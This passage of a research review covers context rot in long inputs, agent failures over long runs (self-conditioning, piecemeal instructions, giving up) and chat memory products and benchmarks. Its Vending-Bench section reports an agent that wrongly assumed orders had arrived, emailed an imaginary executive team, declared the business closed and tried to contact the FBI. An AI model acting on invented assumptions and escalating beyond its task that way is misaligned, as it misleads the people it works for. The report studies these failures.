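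Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern when five open models judged whether evidence supported a claim. They inserted the evidence at 11 positions in filler text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. On one set of claims, Qwen2.5-7B was right 62% of the time without evidence and 82% with the evidence and no filler. When the evidence was in the middle of 16,384 tokens, accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing. When the evidence was at the start, accuracy was at least 69% at every length. Larger models were less sensitive to position, so the bias can be reduced even if it comes from the models' design.

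### Too little practice with long texts

Attention compares tokens by their content, which doesn't indicate how far apart they are, so models also need a position encoding. The most common kind, rotary encoding, rotates the numbers that represent each token through angles that grow with its position, like a set of clock hands moving at different speeds. When the model compares two tokens, the difference between their angles indicates the distance between them.

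A model trained only on texts of up to 8,000 tokens has never processed the angles that correspond to a distance of 100,000 tokens. Developers often compress the scale so that long distances produce angles closer to those in the original training, then train the model further on some long texts. Chroma used one such method, YaRN, to extend the Qwen models it tested from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. An advertised window may therefore include lengths at which the model has had little or no training.

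Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation in Flan-UL2, an older type of model that reads its input in both directions. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the length of its training texts, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions for the relevant information. On longer inputs, it too did worse when the information was in the middle.

Even within the context length used in training, models get less practice with long distances than with short ones. A text of 10,000 tokens contains 9,999 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only 1,000 pairs that are 9,000 tokens apart. Good long documents are also scarce. A long document doesn't necessarily teach a model to use distant information, because the last few sentences are often enough to predict the next word.

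*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested a remedy for this last problem by training Mistral-7B on artificial questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The training largely fixed the model's trouble using information in the middle of a text. The result is good evidence that training data contribute to the position effect, at least in a small model.

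However, training on more long text can also make models perform worse. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on the same 10 billion tokens of books, changing only how much text the models could process at once (the training window). They then tested the models on language understanding and general knowledge, with no extra documents to consult. Scores improved as the training window grew to about 2,048 tokens, then declined. Their explanation is that a model has less need to store information in its weights when that information is already in its context.

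The largest of these models had 750 million weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and the tests didn't measure recall from long inputs, so the results don't directly explain context rot. They do suggest why developers can't solve it simply by using the longest possible texts throughout training.

A lack of training at a given length also can't easily explain why accuracy falls on short inputs. Duan and colleagues found that accuracy fell between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the developers of 2026 models almost certainly trained them on inputs of those lengths.

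### Length without a search problem

All of these causes could make information harder to find. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Yufeng Du and colleagues tested whether models still do worse even when they can find it. They took short problems and inserted filler between the evidence and the question. The problems included adding three variables from a list of 50, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming.

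The first step was to check whether models could recite the evidence and the question exactly, with Paul Graham's essays as filler. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems. Yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2 points lower than without the filler. On the variable sums, its score fell 59 points from 96% within about 7,000 tokens, while its rate of exact recitation fell only 8 points.

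The recitation test was separate from the problem-solving test, so it shows that a model could retrieve the evidence when told to, but not that it did so while solving the problem. One example suggests that retrieval wasn't the only difficulty. The problem defined x1 as 100, x2 as equal to x1, and x3 as x2 plus 46, and asked for x3. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

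That example comes from the second step, in which Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blanks to remove nearly all distraction. With 30,000 blanks, Llama still lost 48 points on the variable sums, and Mistral 7B lost 30 on school mathematics. When the researchers moved the evidence directly before the question, Llama's scores still fell by up to 20 points and Mistral's by up to 17.

In the third step, the researchers masked the filler, blocking all attention to it. The two open models could then attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version. Only the distance between the evidence and the question had changed. The table compares scores without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

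| Model | Filler | Variable sums | School mathematics | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Blanks | 100 → 100 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 68.3 → 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Blanks | 100 → 100 | 83.2 → 89.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 | 86.0 → 84.2 |
| Claude | Blanks | 90.2 → 85.4 | 95.3 → 89.3 | 82.2 → 14.6 | 90.2 → 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Masked | 97.0 → 47.0 | 86.1 → 66.5 | 62.8 → 41.7 | 57.3 → 7.3 |
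| Mistral 7B | Masked | 66.0 → 32.0 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 53.8 → 42.0 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

The strongest results come from two small open models. GPT-4o and Gemini lost little on several tasks, and Gemini even improved at school mathematics. Claude's results are hard to interpret. Its figures for variable sums and programming are identical at every length, which may be a copying error. Its 14.6% on multiple choice is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer. The paper calls the model Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in another. The models date from 2024, or early 2025 if the second label is right.

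Masked tokens receive no attention, so dilution by the filler can't explain the remaining loss. Du and colleagues attribute it to a bias towards familiar positions that models acquire in training. This is plausible, but Llama already lost 11 points on the variable sums with 3,750 masked tokens, about 3% of its advertised window. A long run of empty positions is also an unusual input, and the gap itself may have lowered accuracy. On programming, Llama lost 50 points with masking but only 19.4 with the same number of blanks.

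### Recite, then solve

To reduce this loss, Du and colleagues have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then give it a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics at 26,250 tokens from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so a small part of the gain probably comes from the extra step rather than the shorter input.

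GPT-4o gained less on two sets of questions about longer collections of documents. Its largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens, and it gained nothing on the easier set at 128,000 tokens. The method depends on the first step because the second prompt contains only what the model copied. Du and colleagues left the open models out of this comparison because those models failed to retrieve the right evidence, which made their answers worse.

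### Results without an explanation

Shuffling the surrounding sentences helped models in Chroma's needle tests. None of these causes explains why, since shuffling leaves the length of the text and the position of the needle unchanged. Chroma suggested that the structure of a text might affect attention, but it didn't investigate the mechanism.

The simple dilution formula is also wrong about the effect of distractors. It predicts that four distractors scoring almost as high as the relevant token will cut that token's share of attention by more than half in a text of 1,000 tokens, and by only about 3% in a text of 1 million, where filler already takes most of the attention. But Chroma observed that distractors did more harm as the input grew.

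Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as the context grows. Bernardelle and colleagues found that the two Qwen3 models they tested did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000, although every proposed cause should have been stronger at 8,000. It is also unclear why position made no notable difference in Chroma's needle test but did in Duan and colleagues' experiment, when both answers depended on a single sentence.

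## What goes wrong when the context is an agent's own record of its work?

The tests described so far mostly gave a model a finished text that someone else had written. An agent writes much of its own context, because the software adds the model's reasoning, its action and the result to the record at each step. Agents tend to repeat mistakes in this record, stick to early guesses and give up after a run of failures, often long before the context window is full.

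Suppose an agent is trying to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. It guesses that the payment page loads twice, edits that page, runs a test and gets a 3,000-token error message. It tries two variations of the same fix and gets two more error messages. The context now holds about 10,000 tokens, nearly all about the payment page, while the real fault is in another file. The error messages are accurate, but they're in the context only because the agent guessed wrong.

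The record also grows when the agent makes no progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a benchmark in which coding agents in long conversations increasingly re-read files, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries. All of this lengthened the context without adding information.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An agent rarely starts with all the relevant facts. It learns them from the user and from tool results, and it may commit to an answer too early. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave models the same instruction either all at once or in pieces, and measured how much worse they performed when it came in pieces.

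The experiment used 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the piecemeal version, a second model played the user, first asking how long Jay needed to get ready and then revealing at most one other fact per turn. As a control, the tested models received all the pieces as a list in a single message.

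When the 15 models got the pieces in a single list, they scored 95% as high as they had on the original instructions, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces arrived over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%, and every model did worse on every kind of task. GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 71% on arithmetic and from 93% to 46% on database queries. The paper's introduction gives a smaller average loss, from 90% to 65%.

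Long contexts can't explain most of this loss. Only one of the six tasks, summarizing documents, involved tens of thousands of tokens. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in just two pieces.

The models could often still solve the problems, but much less consistently. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness, made single-message answers much more consistent but helped little in piecemeal conversations.

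In the snowball problem, a model that has received the production rate and the target may answer "three hours" before it learns that Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, which makes the right answer five hours. Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed full solutions too early, filled gaps with assumptions and later relied on their own wrong answers. The performance of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as that of the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

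Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They blame a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret them, not a lack of capability, and report a method that substantially reduces the loss. The two accounts are compatible, since a model might answer early because it assumes the user wants an immediate answer, and the wrong answer would then remain in its context.

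The simulated conversations were in some ways easier than real ones. They always contained all the necessary facts by the end, and they stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so the model could not later replace it with a wrong one.

### Adding up numbers

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model got the knowledge it needed from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only had to carry out the plan.

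Even a small error rate per step compounds over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Its success rate therefore falls to one half at ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

A small improvement in accuracy per step can thus allow a much longer task. But the formula assumes constant accuracy, and in the experiment accuracy fell. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first step, yet within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the fall in accuracy per turn wasn't just the result of carrying old mistakes forward.

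To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the record with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the record had the same number of turns and nearly the same length.

When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that length alone does some harm. Three of the largest open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But the large models also made more errors as the number of errors in the record increased.

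Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which would explain why greater size didn't solve the problem.

Reasoning models did much better. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 was equally accurate at turn 100 whether its earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Its written reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to get the right result instead of continuing the pattern, or that removing earlier reasoning from the context helped. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step didn't stop self-conditioning. Telling models to check their earlier totals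 didn't fully solve it, because the checks used up the context and introduced new mistakes.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add more than six.

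Reasoning solved the problem here but not in Laban and Hayashi's conversations. One likely explanation is that a model can recompute a sum from the dictionary and the list of words, ignoring its earlier answers. With a half-specified request, it has no such way to find out which of its assumptions are wrong.

Real agents seem to have similar trouble. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because it's often unclear which steps in a realistic task were mistakes.

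### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can run a simple simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers through a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices and instructs a sub-agent to restock the machine and collect the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten consecutive days. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

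The context held only the latest 30,000 tokens of history. To make up for this, the agent could save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, or 12,500 per message, so the total probably counts the same history many times.

The table gives results from February 2025, with five runs for each model and one for a human, who worked for five hours.

| Participant | Mean net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
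|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of stock and average sales in its best run and noticed that it sold more at weekends, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model went off course in some runs and rarely recovered.

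Claude's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed its orders had arrived when they had not, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business, sent urgent emails to an imaginary executive team and announced it was closing down. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when agents broke down and when their context filled up, and inferred that memory limits weren't the cause. This is good evidence against the idea that agents fail once old text starts to drop out of the context, but it doesn't rule out memory problems later in a run. Once the context is full, each new step pushes out older text, so an agent could lose an important fact much later. Saved notes help only if the agent reads them, and Claude wrote long daily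 summaries that it never retrieved.

*AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer test of vending agents, reports that a successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the simulation to a full year, and that in its Arena version several agents compete with one machine each. *AutoVend* also notes that final outcomes give little information about why an agent succeeded or failed. Two agents could both finish with $400, one because it forgot an order and the other because it set bad prices.

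### Playing Pokémon

Pokémon games, which take a person tens of hours to finish, became an informal test of long-running agents in 2025. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. As the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, about a tenth of the model's window, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got stuck for long stretches when it played Pokémon Red on a public livestream.

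The Gemini observation fits self-conditioning, since a model can continue the pattern in a long history of button presses. It is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the game also changed as the context grew. An agent may repeat itself late in the game partly because the current puzzle is harder than the earlier ones.

### Returning to an unfinished task

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a common kind of request, in which a user returns to an earlier task on a website after asking for several unrelated things, and doesn't want to repeat the details.

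The researchers split 56 web tasks into two parts, where the second part depended on information from the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later be asked to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context was between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens long. The agent then started the second part on the last web page of an unrelated task.

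Success rates were roughly 40% to 50% without the unrelated records. According to the paper's abstract, they fell below 10% in long contexts, but the drop varied a lot between models. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, while the reasoning model o4-mini fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

The next table shows the results of the runs with unrelated records, averaged over the lengths. Llama 4 ran only up to 75,000 tokens, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

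| Model | Succeeded | Returned to the right website but failed | Never returned to the right website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 25.1% | 26.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.7% | 37.4% | 40.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.1% | 42.9% | 40.0% |

In the table, the most common outcome for three of the four models was that the agent never got back to the right website. Most of these agents carried on with the latest unrelated task. For example, an agent that should have been looking for a park map on the Six Flags site might search for restaurants on Yelp. These results suggest that retrieval mattered more than Albayaydh and colleagues imply. They summarize the study as showing that agents mainly lost track of their objective and got stuck in loops, rather than failing to retrieve information.

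Some agents recalled only part of what they needed. One returned to the right cruise company's website but forgot that the user wanted a cruise from Miami to the Bahamas, so it ran a general search and stopped.

Many agents also got stuck in loops, retrying the same ineffective action until they ran out of steps, even though their instructions told them to recognize loops and try something else. Longer contexts lowered the success rate, but the mix of errors showed no clear trend as the context grew.

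Chung and colleagues also had the model summarize the relevant history before each action, which helped modestly at 150,000 tokens. In a few cases, however, the agent continued with the unrelated task even though the summary was relevant.

### More steps or more tokens?

Every step adds tokens, so agents that take more steps also have longer contexts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on short artificial tasks, such as tracking several account balances through up to 32 operations, to separate the effects of step count and context length. In the normal version, the operations arrived one per turn and the model could see the whole history. A second version had the same number of turns but carried forward only the current state and a limited part of the history. A third put all the operations in a single message.

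Shortening the history hurt performance, although it should have helped if length were the main problem. Each doubling of the number of operations reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and 50% with the shortened one. When all the operations came in one message, the reduction was about 33%, though success was lower to begin with. Mittal concludes that agents fail because of the number of steps, not the length of the context.

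The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Shortening the history also removed earlier work that the agent may have needed, so length wasn't the only thing that changed. Records of 32 brief operations are also probably only a few thousand tokens long, too short to show much about contexts of 100,000 tokens. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite in their adding task, where keeping only the latest turns improved accuracy. The model needed only the latest total from its history, and older turns mainly supplied bad examples.

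Mittal's results show that agents can fail after a modest number of steps. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one item at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16. These were small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The paper's projections for longer tasks are unreliable. It reports a mean accuracy of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but its own formula gives 0.61^8, or about 2%.

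Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied longer and more realistic runs. Four leading open models, including GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5, with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, answered difficult questions by searching the web or a collection of documents. In long runs, the models often gave up or offered an answer that was wrong and that they described as uncertain, although much of the window was still free. On one set of questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way. This behavior is different from hurrying to finish near the context limit.

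Even on questions that a model usually got right, many failed runs ended with the model giving up or giving an uncertain answer.

To separate length from content, Xia and colleagues had another model label each step as a struggle if the agent was making no progress or repeating failed attempts. Among runs of similar length, those with a larger share of struggling steps were generally more likely to end in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer. So were longer runs, when compared with shorter ones that had a similar share of struggling steps. Both length and a record of failure therefore seem to matter, but harder questions probably cause longer runs, more struggling and more failures, so these correlations alone don't show that the record causes agents to give up.

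Changing the record gives better evidence. Prompting GLM-4.7 to keep searching barely helped, and 57.8% of its runs still ended in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer. When the software instead compacted the record each time it reached 32,000 tokens, that share fell to 1.4%, and correct answers rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. Removing old failures from the context thus kept the agents searching, with more than twice as many tool calls, but 41.6% of runs ended with no answer.

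These studies point to more than one cause. More steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake, and a longer context makes the right information harder to find. The content of the record also has its own effect. Sinha and colleagues' experiment shows this most clearly because they kept the number of steps the same and changed only the earlier answers.

### Forgetting, misjudging and failing to recover

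An agent has a memory failure if it can't use information it had earlier. It has a judgement failure if it draws a bad conclusion from the information available. It fails to recover if it stays on a wrong course despite evidence that the course is wrong. The main failures in these studies fit these categories roughly as follows.

| Failure | Main category |
|---|---|
| A web agent forgets the cruise route | Memory |
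| A web agent continues an unrelated task | Memory, with some poor judgement |
| A model answers before it has all the requirements | Judgement |
| A vending agent assumes that an order has arrived | Judgement |
| A model makes more errors after seeing its own errors | Recovery |
| An agent repeats an action that has already failed | Recovery |
| A search agent gives up on a question it could answer | Judgement and recovery |

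The categories overlap in practice. For example, an agent may repeat a failed search because the first attempt is no longer in its context, which is a memory failure, or because the attempt is still there and the agent copies it.

One of Laban and Hayashi's experiments gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. After giving the requirements piecemeal over a conversation, the user restated them all in a final message, and the model got one more try. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the requirements at the start, 59.1% in the piecemeal conversation and 76.6% after the restatement. Restating the requirements recovered a little over half of the lost points for GPT-4o and a little under half for GPT-4o mini.

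Forgetting can't easily explain the rest of the loss, because the final message contained everything the model needed. This test differed from the single-message test only in the earlier conversation, which included the model's own premature answers. Forgetting may not explain all of the recovered half either, since part of that gain could come from having another try.

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models' high scores on MRCR, the test of finding one passage among close imitations, suggest that they would forget less in a task like the web-agent test. But MRCR doesn't test whether a model can detect errors in its own earlier work, so higher scores are little evidence of better judgement or recovery. Larger context windows wouldn't necessarily improve those abilities either. An agent that has tried the same bad idea forty times may do better if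 its context doesn't include all forty attempts, provided that it still records that the idea failed.

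## What could the chat products of 2025 recall from earlier sessions?

By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all carry some information from one conversation into the next. The software saved text from or about earlier chats and put some of it into the context of a new one, without changing the model's weights. These features were good at recalling a user's job, interests and preferences, but less reliable for the details of a project, such as what the user had decided and why.

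### Dates and availability

ChatGPT's first memory feature kept a list of short notes called saved memories. A user could tell ChatGPT to remember something, or the model could save a detail on its own. In April 2025, ChatGPT also began drawing on a user's past chats. Anthropic started with a search of old chats that ran only when the user asked, and added automatic memory a month later.

The table's dates for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a page the company kept updating. The dates for Claude come from Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025).

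| Date | Feature | Available to |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | ChatGPT: saved memories (test) | A small share of free and Plus users |
| September 2024 | ChatGPT: saved memories | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT: use of all past chats | Plus and Pro users |
| 3 June 2025 | ChatGPT: lightweight use of recent chats | Free users |
| August 2025 | Claude: search of past chats on request | Max, Team and Enterprise users |
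| 11 September 2025 | Claude: automatic memory | Team and Enterprise users |

Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* presented automatic memory as a way for teams to continue complex work without explaining the background again. Each project had its own memory, so a team could, in VentureBeat's example, keep its plans for a product launch separate from its conversations about clients. Anthropic later extended automatic memory to individual users, including those on the free plan.

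Gemini could also recall past conversations by August 2025, according to Engadget, and Google had tested using people's search history to personalize its answers.

### One decision, two designs

Suppose a developer is building an appointment app for a clinic. In March, she asks a model whether to store appointment times in UTC, the international reference time, or in the clinic's local time. The model recommends local time, because a 9 a.m. appointment has to stay at 9 a.m. when the clocks change, and she agrees. In May, a colleague proposes converting everything to UTC. The developer opens a new chat and asks whether that's a good idea.

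One design keeps a profile of the user. A background process picks out what seems useful from the March chat and merges it into a summary of everything known about the user, rewriting or dropping older material to keep the summary short. When the developer opens the new chat in May, the software inserts the summary before her first message. Nobody has to ask for it, which helps if she has forgotten the March conversation.

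However, the profile may record only that she is building an appointment app in Python. It might also record that the app uses local time but leave out the reason, so the model would have no argument against the colleague's proposal. If the model receives only the profile, it can't recover the missing details.

A profile can also be out of date. Claude's first automatic memory rebuilt its summary every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A decision made in the morning could therefore be missing from a new chat that afternoon.

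The other design keeps the old chats and searches them when needed. The model writes a search query, a tool returns the passages that match it best, and the software adds them to the context. If a search in May finds the right passage, the model can read the March discussion word for word, including the reason about the clocks.

This design can fail in several ways. The model may not search at all, especially if the developer doesn't mention an earlier conversation. A search for "convert to UTC" might return a chat about server logs instead. It might also find the message in which the developer agreed, but miss the explanation a few messages earlier. If she changed her mind in April, the search could still return the March decision. The search may also exclude the relevant chat. Claude searches either the chats outside projects or those within a single project, so it would miss the decision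 if the developer made it inside a project and asked about it outside, or the reverse.

A product can use both a profile and search, as Claude did from September 2025. The profile supplies general background, and the search can fill in details.

### What ChatGPT stored about one user

Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, looked at what the April 2025 memory feature had recorded about him. He had first assumed that ChatGPT searched his old chats, but an investigation by Johann Rehberger indicated that it kept a detailed summary and inserted it into each new chat. Willison asked ChatGPT to print this summary in full. The reply was long and specific, though it may not have been an exact copy because the model generated it.

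The summary had four headings:

- **Assistant Response Preferences** covered how he liked ChatGPT to answer. He enjoyed playful personas but expected practical content.
- **Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights** described his interests, including databases, several programming languages and the energy use of AI.
- **Helpful User Insights** recorded that he lived in Half Moon Bay, California, cooked, and was especially fond of pelicans.
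- **User Interaction Metadata** held statistics such as his device, his average message length and how often he used each model.

The entries Willison quotes describe him well, but they would not help much in resuming a piece of work. One records that he explored ways to speed up SQLite, a database program, but not which he chose or why. A similar profile of the clinic's developer would probably include Python and scheduling software but might omit how the app stores time.

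The profile also affected chats in which Willison didn't want it. When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay". He also had to repeat a test of whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because the profile had revealed where he lived. He wanted memory that applied only within a chosen project, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

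### Five kinds of recall

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of chat memory with 500 questions that cover five abilities. Chroma later used it to compare full and shortened histories. The examples below illustrate these abilities with the clinic app.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a stated fact | How does the app store appointment times? |
| Combining several sessions | How many features have we postponed? |
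| Replacing an outdated fact | The clinic changed its closing time in April. When does it close now? |
| Reasoning about time | Did we add text reminders before or after we chose local time? |
| Declining to answer | Which payment company did we choose? (The chats never mentioned one.) |

A system can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a system that stores every statement but ignores the dates may accurately recall the clinic's old closing time but give it as the current one.

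The test's simulated users mention the important facts in passing. For example, a user asking for help with car insurance might mention that they bought a car last month. Wu and colleagues mixed the relevant conversations with unrelated ones to make two standard versions, one with histories of about 115,000 tokens and one with histories of 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

They also tested two commercial products, ChatGPT and the chatbot service Coze, in August 2024. Both products offered memory only through their websites, so people had to type in the conversations. This limited the test to 97 questions and histories of three to six sessions, about a tenth as long as those in the shorter standard version. For comparison, GPT-4o answered the same kind of question with the full history in its context.

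| System | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | GPT-4o | 91.8% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o mini | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| Coze | GPT-4o | 33.0% |
| Coze | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.7% |

ChatGPT answered about a third fewer questions correctly from memory than the same model did with the full text of the earlier sessions. It usually saved a fact as soon as the user mentioned it, but often altered it later while compressing its notes. Coze more often failed to save the fact at all. Both products did worse when an answer required information from several sessions. On those questions, ChatGPT scored 64.7% with GPT-4o mini and 44.1% with GPT-4o, while Coze scored below 15% with either model. It's unclear why ChatGPT did better with the smaller model, and part of the gap could be chance because there were so few questions.

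Neither product recalled anything the assistant had said, so Wu and colleagues left out questions about the assistant's statements. This memory gap is serious for project work. In the clinic example, the model gave the reason for using local time, so these products would have lost that reason unless the developer had repeated it herself.

These results describe ChatGPT's saved memories of 2024, not the version that began using past chats in April 2025. OpenAI's own figures give some idea of how that version performed. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI measured ChatGPT's 2025 factual recall at 67.9% and its accuracy over time at 52.2%. OpenAI published these figures to promote the 2025 version's replacement, so it had an interest in making the older version look weak. Its questions also differed from LongMemEval's,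 so the scores aren't comparable.

### What is lost in a summary

Wu and colleagues also built their own memory systems to find out which design works best. They compared storing old chats as whole sessions, as single rounds (one user message and the reply), and as short summaries or lists of facts.

Replacing the original text with summaries or facts generally lowered accuracy because details were lost. Lists of facts did help with questions that required information from several sessions. Wu and colleagues suggest that facts in a simple, uniform format are easier to find and combine. A profile may therefore be useful for counting the features the developer has postponed, but not for explaining why she postponed one of them.

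The system worked best when it kept the original text and used the extracted facts only as extra search labels. Compared with searching the text alone, this improved retrieval by 9.4% and answer accuracy by 5.4% on average. For questions about time, retrieval improved by 7% to 11% when the system also labelled stored text with the dates of the events in it and a strong model worked out which period the question referred to. A small model often got the period wrong.

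GPT-4o correctly answered 72.0% of the questions about the 1.5-million-token histories when it received only the ten labelled rounds that matched best. With an entire 115,000-token history in its context, it answered 64.0% correctly. A good search through a long history can thus work better than reading all of a much shorter one. But GPT-4o's accuracy with search was still well below the 92.4% it scored when it received only the relevant sessions.

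### The trouble with LoCoMo

LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues introduced in 2024, is another common test of long-term memory. It consists of long conversations between two people with invented personalities, spread over as many as 35 sessions. The questions ask for single facts, combinations of facts, the timing of events and conclusions that require outside knowledge. Some "adversarial" questions contain a false premise, and the right response is to say that the conversation doesn't contain the answer.

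*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems now score close to the maximum on LoCoMo. There are several reasons not to conclude much from these scores.

The conversations in LoCoMo are short. *RecMem* (2026) puts their average length at about 16,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the 200,000-token window that Claude Sonnet 4 launched with. A model can read the whole conversation, so a high score doesn't require a memory system. The conversations are also between people, so they don't test whether an assistant can recall its own advice. Wu and colleagues add that LoCoMo doesn't test whether a system updates facts that have changed.

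The 1,540 questions used in *RecMem* also cover only ten conversations. A system that handles one conversation badly could get many questions wrong, so the scores are less certain than they would be with 1,540 unrelated questions.

The most important problem is that researchers usually leave out the adversarial questions, so a system that invents an answer whenever it finds nothing loses no points for it. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) gives the full total as 1,986 questions, so the omission removes 446 of them, or more than a fifth. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) explains that most of the systems it compares don't support such questions. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (October 2026) still omits them.

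*RecMem* traces this practice to several earlier papers, including one about Mem0, a commercial memory product. Buyers of memory software should check whether an advertised LoCoMo score includes the adversarial questions. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence that the product will decline to answer when it lacks the information.

### Old facts and new facts

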